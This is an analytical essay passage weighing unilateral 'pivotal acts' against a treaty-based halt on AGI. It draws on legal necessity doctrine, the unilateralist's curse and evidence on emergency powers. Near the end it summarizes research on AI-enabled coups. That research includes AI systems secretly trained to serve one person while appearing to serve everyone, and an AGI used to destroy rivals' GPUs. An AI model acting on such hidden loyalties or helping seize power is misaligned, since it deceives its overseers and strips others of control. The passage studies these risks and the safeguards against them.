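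The companies have done slightly more. On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also asked Congress to require outside testing and let a regulator block dangerous models. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

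Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that some companies will slow down without being forced to. But a leading model usually stays ahead for about that long, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. Also, OpenAI's proposal would permit a superintelligence, which MIRI's draft treaty would forbid.

Trager sees little hope at present for a binding treaty on the pace of AI, because China and the United States each seem to believe they must beat the other. He proposes an international body to set standards for AI, modeled on the boards that oversee global finance. Such a body could build some of the trust and expertise a treaty would need, but standards alone would not stop anyone from building AGI.

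A treaty may therefore come too late. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty. If his successor began at once and moved as fast as the New START negotiators, countries could sign in early 2030. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, with median dates ranging from 2028 to 2033. A treaty signed in 2030 would be too late if the 2028 date is right, but about three years early if the 2033 date is.

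Agreement could also come faster than the Cold War suggests. Soares told Greenberg that many people in power are privately alarmed but afraid of sounding alarmist. If he is right, official opinion could change quickly once a few prominent people speak openly, since the others already agree. The statements of 2026 are some evidence for this, although Trump's response shows that one unconvinced leader can still block a treaty.

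### What voters want

American voters seem to favor more restraint than their president does. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly.

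These answers don't show that a majority would support a halt. Someone who wants safety rules may also want the companies to keep building, and someone who answered "too quickly" may be worried about jobs or schools rather than extinction. The answers also come from Americans, so they don't measure opinion in China. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people did sign a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. But the signers chose to take part, so their number is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

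Elections may matter more. Wiblin reports that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, and he thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash. They would need four Republican senators to get an AI bill past a filibuster, which he considers achievable. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives, which he expects to be hard.

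He suggests starting with measures both parties already like, such as better protection against the theft of AI models and stricter controls on chip exports. He thinks export controls would strengthen the United States' position if it ever wanted a treaty with China. But they might also convince China that the United States was trying to win the race, which would make a treaty harder to get.

### Whether a halt would need harsh controls

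Vivek Haldar warned that an agreed halt could itself become oppressive. AI chips are useful for almost anything, so inspectors might have to learn what a great many people and companies are doing with their computers. Governments already control uranium, which people often compare to AI chips, but uranium has few uses, and inspectors can watch a power plant without watching everyone who uses its electricity.

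The draft treaty has to restrict research for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Governments would have to either stop the research or monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes. Scher and colleagues prefer to stop the research, which they estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do. This would protect most people's privacy but restrict those researchers' freedom.

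They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. A treaty would at least give countries time to decide who should have such power. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a 2023 post, adds that even after a company had built a safe AGI, someone would need nearly the same controls to stop others from building an unsafe one.

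A reader of that post was not reassured. He said that democracies divide power because they can't rely on the goodwill of officials, and that he could not imagine an institution able to prevent AGI forever but unable to suppress dissent. His worry is reasonable, and supporters of a halt should take this risk into account. Suppose that a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 25% to 10% but add a 5% chance of permanent dictatorship. The halt would be worthwhile only if permanent dictatorship were less than three times as bad as extinction.

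Supporters of a treaty can reply that people could contest, amend and leave it. Contesting it would be easiest in countries with independent courts and a free press, where legislators could also refuse to fund the inspections. Many people elsewhere would lack these protections. Scher and colleagues allow for amendments, including to the training limits, but they want few parties to have a say so that the coalition can react quickly. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council in charge, so those two governments could change the rules for most of the world without consulting it.

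Withdrawal is an even harder problem. If any country could leave and start building a superintelligence, the halt would protect nobody, so the coalition would have to act against countries that left and those that never joined. It could release them from the treaty's other duties but not from the ban. For those countries, the halt would rest on force, just as a pivotal act would. But unlike someone whose GPU was melted in a pivotal act, they would know the rules and could argue against them before anyone enforced them.

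## How to test a claim of necessity

A court that hears a plea of necessity asks the defendant to prove several separate things. It doesn't assume that he is lying, but sincerity is never enough. Diplomats and philosophers have worked out similar conditions for governments, and most of these also apply to a pivotal act.

### What a criminal court asks

In July 1884, an English yacht sank in the South Atlantic and left three men and a cabin boy in an open boat with almost no food or water. After about twenty days the captain, Tom Dudley, and another sailor, Edwin Stephens, killed the boy, who was already very ill, and the three men ate him. A ship picked them up four days later. In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the judges accepted that the men would probably have died otherwise, but convicted them of murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked who was to judge this sort of necessity,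 and objected that the plea left the decision to the people who stood to gain from it. The government later reduced the death sentences to six months in prison.

An AGI developer would also be deciding whether an act was necessary when he stood to gain from it, and the act would risk other people's lives. His case is stronger than the sailors' in one respect. They killed one person so that three could live, while he would be trying to save everyone, including the people he endangered.

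American law is more generous. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, allows someone to break the law if he believes this is necessary to avoid a greater harm, even if that harm is not imminent. But a person who was reckless in causing or judging the emergency can still be guilty of any crime that requires only recklessness.

California's standard jury instructions are stricter. The defendant has to show that each of these is more likely than not:

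1. He acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
2. He had no adequate legal alternative.
3. His acts did not create a greater danger than the one he avoided.
4. He believed that the acts were necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed it too.
6. He did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A San Francisco jury recently heard this kind of plea about AI. On 22 February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, and other members of the protest group Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. When her trial began, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer would argue necessity, though it was not yet clear whether the judge would allow it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of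 four misdemeanors, rejecting her argument that the blockade was necessary, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. The judge later dismissed one count on free-speech grounds, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She was sentenced to 14 days, which meant seven days in jail.

Jurors don't give reasons, and their verdict doesn't bind any other court. They could have believed everything Russell told them about AI and still convicted her. A padlock on one office would not have stopped anyone from building AGI, and the police had told the protesters that they could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*.

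Some judges would not let a jury consider such a plea. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had splashed fake blood around an Arizona tax office to oppose American aid to El Salvador. A federal appeals court held that people who break one law to protest against something else can never plead necessity, partly because they can always petition Congress, however unlikely that is to work. This rule seems too harsh for a danger that could kill everyone, since a failed petition would not prevent those deaths. But people who lose a political argument often come to believe that petitioning is useless, and the judges didn't want that belief to excuse breaking the law.

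### Necessity between states

On the night of 29 December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. At least one American died. Britain called it self-defense. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that warning the people on board would have been useless, and that its forces had done nothing excessive. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this test the next year. He insisted that Britain had met it, but regretted that Britain had not apologized at the time.

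Lawyers still use the *Caroline* standard to judge attacks on an enemy who has not yet struck. A pivotal act planned for years would have trouble meeting its requirement of "no moment for deliberation". A defender could reply that Webster was thinking of ships, and that waiting until the danger is instant makes no sense when an AGI could win within hours. The American government made a similar argument about weapons of mass destruction in 2002, saying that the concept of an imminent threat had to adapt to enemies who give no warning. A year later it invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The argument may be right in principle, but an attacker who doesn't wait for visible preparations is relying on a forecast.

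Countries also plead necessity when they break other obligations, such as those in a trade agreement. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, covered this plea in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state can plead necessity only if breaking its obligation is "the only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community. A state that has contributed to the situation cannot use the plea, though under the commission's commentary a trivial contribution doesn't count.

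Article 26 rules out the plea of necessity for breaches of the most basic norms, including the ban on aggression, so a country that bombed a foreign data center would have to claim self-defense instead. Under Article 27, the obligation comes back into force when the emergency ends, and a state whose plea succeeds may still owe compensation, for example for melting other countries' GPUs.

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of these rules in 1997. Hungary had agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube with Czechoslovakia, but stopped work because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. The judges said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, which helps the defenders, who don't claim to know when AGI will arrive. But the judges ruled against Hungary, finding that it had shown only uncertain dangers, had other ways to deal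 with them, and had helped to bring about the situation. They added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

The rule against claiming necessity in an emergency you helped cause is awkward for any AGI developer. Without it, anyone could create a danger and then claim special powers to deal with it. But it would be absurd to apply the rule to the act itself and let everyone die because the only person who could save them was partly to blame. An arsonist who has second thoughts is right to carry a family out of the house he set on fire, but the rescue doesn't entitle him to go free or to run the fire department. The rule likewise limits what a developer can ask for after acting, and it is a good reason to give the power to act to someone else while there is still time.

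### Walzer's supreme emergency

The strictest conditions apply to deliberately killing innocent people. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer thought a government might be justified in doing this in what Winston Churchill had called a supreme emergency, when the danger is close, unusual and horrifying, and can't be met in any other way. Neither a close but ordinary danger, such as losing a battle, nor a horrifying but distant one is enough.

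Walzer's main example was the British bombing of German cities. In 1940 and 1941, Britain was fighting Nazi Germany almost alone and could hit back only with bombers. Walzer thought attacking cities might have been defensible then. Once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, there were other ways to win it. But the bombing continued until 1945, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed. By then Britain had the aircraft, the crews and a command whose job was to bomb cities.

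Human extinction is horrifying enough to meet Walzer's standard. The standard also requires that the danger be close and that nothing else would prevent it, and Yudkowsky and Critch disagreed about both. The bombing also shows that a justified measure can continue after the justification has ended. Whoever enforced a worldwide ban on AGI would have their own staff, machines and habits by the time someone solved alignment, and might keep enforcing it.

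Walzer thought that leaders who kill innocent people in an emergency to save their country violate those people's rights and are guilty of wrongdoing, even if they had to do it. A defender of pivotal acts can accept this with little change to their argument, but they could not then present the act as something nobody has to answer for.

### Breaking the rule openly

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed a way to hold people accountable when they claim necessity. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he worried that officials facing a catastrophe would secretly break the law if it allowed no exceptions. He also worried that if lawmakers wrote exceptions into the law, officials would gradually use them for ordinary problems.

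Gross would keep the rule as it is. An official who believes that only breaking the rule can prevent a catastrophe may break it, but must say publicly what he did and why. The public then decides what happens to him. Legislators can pass a law protecting him, a jury can acquit him, and voters can reelect him. He can also lose his office, be sued or go to prison. Because he can't know the outcome beforehand, he has a strong reason to break the rule only when he is very sure it's necessary.

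Abraham Lincoln did something close to this in 1861. After the Civil War began, he expanded the army and spent money without the approval of Congress, which was not in session. In July he told its members what he had done, and in August they approved his military orders. They could have refused, although that would have been difficult during a war.

That difficulty is a weakness in Gross's proposal. Frightened people tend to approve of whoever seems to have protected them, and those who suffered most may be foreigners who have no vote. Still, the proposal would test a developer's sincerity, because a developer who was certain that the alternative was extinction should be willing to go to prison for preventing it. Kaufmyn met this part of the test. She acted in public, stood trial and went to jail, and said beforehand that she was willing to accept the consequences.

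### Three actors compared

These sources disagree on some points, but six conditions recur in them or follow from them. The danger must be imminent. There must be no alternative, the act must be likely to work, and it must do less harm than it prevents. Whoever acts should not have caused the emergency, and should have to answer for the act later. The table applies these conditions to three actors that shut down other people's AGI projects by force. A developer uses its own AGI to destroy GPUs around the world. A state bombs or hacks foreign data centers. A group of treaty states first halts its own projects, then moves from warnings and sanctions to an attack on a project that continues.

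| Condition | One developer acting alone | A state acting alone | States acting under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Disputed, and the developer judges its own rivals | Disputed, though a state has intelligence services | Disputed, but several governments see the evidence |
| No alternative | Fails if it never asked a government for help | Fails if it never tried to negotiate | Passes if warnings and sanctions have failed |
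| Likely success | Depends on whether its own AGI is aligned | Can destroy known sites, but may start a war | Similar, with more inspectors and fewer places to hide |
| Proportion | Passes only if extinction is otherwise likely, since it endangers everyone | Depends on the target and the risk of nuclear war | Best if it hits one project, but war is still possible |
| Clean hands | Fails, because it built an AGI | Fails if it encouraged its own companies to race | Partly fails, because the main members led the race |
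| Later accountability | Fails if nobody can overrule it | Partial, through its own courts and voters | Partial, through other members and published rules |

The first four rows depend on disputed facts. If AGI is decades away, nobody meets the imminence test, and if alignment is very hard, the developer's act is unlikely to succeed. The proportion row depends on how likely extinction is without the act. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate will tolerate much more damage than someone who accepts the median researcher's 10%, who will not risk a nuclear war over one data center.

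The last two rows depend much less on forecasts. Even if Yudkowsky is right about everything else, a lone developer will have helped to build the technology that caused the emergency, and nobody will be able to overrule it afterwards unless it has given someone that power in advance. A state does better on accountability only if its courts and elections still work, and even then they make it accountable to its own citizens but not to the people it bombs.

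The treaty column is too favorable in one respect, because under international law a treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't agreed to it. A member that breaks the treaty has already accepted its rules and penalties, but if the target never joined, the treaty gives the coalition no more right to attack it than a single state would have. The coalition would need a valid claim of self-defense or permission from the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto the request. The United States and China are both permanent members, so an agreement between them would remove two possible vetoes.

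### The unilateralist's curse

A claim of necessity can also be unreliable because of how many people are in a position to make one. Suppose twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one decides the opposite and goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to show how well-meaning people can produce a bad result without any bias. Each person is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the most optimistic one decides the outcome for everyone by acting alone.

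The same thing happens at auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much.

If each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging an act necessary, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 5%, that chance is about 23% for five actors and 64% for twenty. A 5% error rate may be optimistic. In one of the model's examples, the act's harm equals the typical error in estimating its value. A single actor then gets it wrong about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is about half.

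Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to lift the curse:

- **Talk first.** The actors share their evidence, which may end the disagreement.
- **Discount your own judgment.** Each actor asks how good the act would be if everyone else who could take it had looked at it and declined. In a simple version of the model, someone who is the only possible actor should go ahead whenever his estimate is above zero. With four possible actors, each should wait until his estimate is a full typical error above zero.
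- **Leave it to the group.** Each actor accepts the result of a vote or the decision of an existing institution, even if he still disagrees.

Requiring a majority vote greatly reduces the risk of a wrongful act if the actors' errors are independent. With five actors who are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 0.1%, compared with 23% that at least one is wrong if any of them can act alone. But if all five have read the same mistaken intelligence report about a rival, they will tend to make the same error. The chance of a wrongful act is then close to 5%, and voting won't reduce it.

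The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect all agents, because rational agents who know how fallible they are can largely avoid it. That's true in theory, but an AGI developer would need to know roughly how many others could have acted and chose not to, and secret projects would hide this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that acting without society's consent has often turned out well. It points out that even the paper on the curse concedes that history doesn't clearly support always deferring to the group. This is a fair warning against conformity in general, but most of the mavericks people now admire did things that others could argue with or undo, and the curse is worse when the act is irreversible.

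The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic participant can then block it. If twenty countries each have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good AI treaty, the chance that at least one does is again 64%. A treaty that takes effect once enough countries have joined avoids this problem, although it leaves out the countries that refuse.

Defenders of pivotal acts reasonably reply that the curse applies equally to whoever builds AGI first. Every developer must judge whether its own system is safe to switch on, and the most optimistic developer will switch one on first. Stopping all the other developers would leave fewer people able to switch on an unsafe system by mistake, so anyone who takes the curse seriously should want somebody to stop them.

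This reply supports limiting how many people can make the decision, but a developer who appoints himself is still subject to the curse. He would be the one who first trusted his own AGI enough to use it and was most alarmed by everyone else's. Overconfidence about his own work could easily produce both judgments. If he is the only person who can act, *N* is 1 and the curse disappears, but he also can't learn from others who considered the same step and decided against it.

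### Whether people give emergency power back

Soares expects the people who carry out a pivotal act to hand over power when the danger has passed. No one has held that kind of power before, and the closest evidence comes from governments that declare an emergency. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the political scientist Anna Lührmann and her coauthor Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode while a state of emergency was in force. The revised version published in *Comparative Politics*, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), gives a figure of 75%.

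Both figures are relative, so they can sound more alarming than they are. If 5% of democracies eroded in a normal year, a 59% increase would raise that to about 8%, and most emergencies would still end without lasting damage.

They also don't show how much of the erosion the emergencies caused. A war or an attempted coup can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also weaken democracy directly. A leader who already wants to escape the courts may declare one as a pretext, so the emergency is partly a result of his plans. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of serious illness and may also make the patient worse.

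The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey also reports a clear link between emergencies and the faster erosion of democracy. Five countries are too few to show how common this is, but two of them show what makes leaders give power back. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, declared an emergency in June 1975, jailed her opponents and censored the press. She called an election in early 1977, apparently expecting to win, and left office when she lost. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Enough of its members got inside to vote against martial law, many of the soldiers were reluctant to stop them, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

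Rome provides a longer test, since for some three centuries its officials could appoint a dictator to deal with a crisis, usually for no more than six months. Dozens of men held the post and gave it up, while other officials stayed in office and no dictator commanded the only army. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the dictatorship after winning civil wars, when nobody could make them resign. Sulla resigned anyway, but Caesar made himself dictator for life. Someone who can't be forced to give up power may still do so, as Soares hopes, but two cases with opposite outcomes are poor grounds for relying on it.

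### Judging someone stronger than the judge

Gross's proposal depends on the public being able to punish an official who was wrong. After a pivotal act, it usually couldn't. An unaligned AGI might kill everyone, and a successful act would leave the developer more powerful than any court. The developer would face an ordinary trial only if the attempt failed harmlessly. If an attempt had a 50% chance of killing everyone, a 30% chance of success and a 20% chance of failing harmlessly, there would be only a 20% chance that the developer could be punished.

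Even a developer who surrendered voluntarily would be hard to judge. The evidence that a rival was about to destroy the world would be on computers he had melted, and most of the experts who could explain it might work for him. The jury would also know that he had chosen to stand trial and could change his mind. It might acquit him out of gratitude or fear, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

Any effective safeguard therefore has to be in place before the act. Researchers have begun to work on this because a small group could use advanced AI to seize power for much worse reasons. People who wanted to overthrow a government have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, as some of the South Korean soldiers in effect did. If AI systems did the same work, the leader would need far fewer people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar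 of the research organization Forethought, describes three ways this could go wrong. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could secretly train systems to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. And a few people could have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

Their main safeguards are:

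- **Rules for the AI.** Developers train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks.
- **Audits.** Independent experts look for secret loyalties, and strong security keeps insiders from adding them.
- **Shared access.** Several groups, including different branches of government, can use the most capable systems, so that no one faction has them to itself.
- **Openness.** Companies tell outsiders what their systems can do and how they use them internally.

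Most of these would also prevent a developer from carrying out a pivotal act on its own, and they can conflict with the defenders' aims. Shared access could give more people the means to build something dangerous. The conflict is smaller if other people can use the system only under supervision and cannot copy it. A parliament could still use an AGI this way to check a developer's claims, without having its own.

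Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in the constitution it published in January 2026, which states the values it tries to train into its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether others can still check or undo the result, and whether the actor is open about what it is doing. A secret plan to melt the world's GPUs would do badly on all three.

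A company that writes such a rule can also remove it, and nobody yet knows whether training like this would hold in an AGI. But outsiders can check for the rule before an emergency. A developer that wanted to keep the option of a pivotal act would have to leave the rule out or build in an exception for itself, and an auditor could find either in time for a court to intervene.
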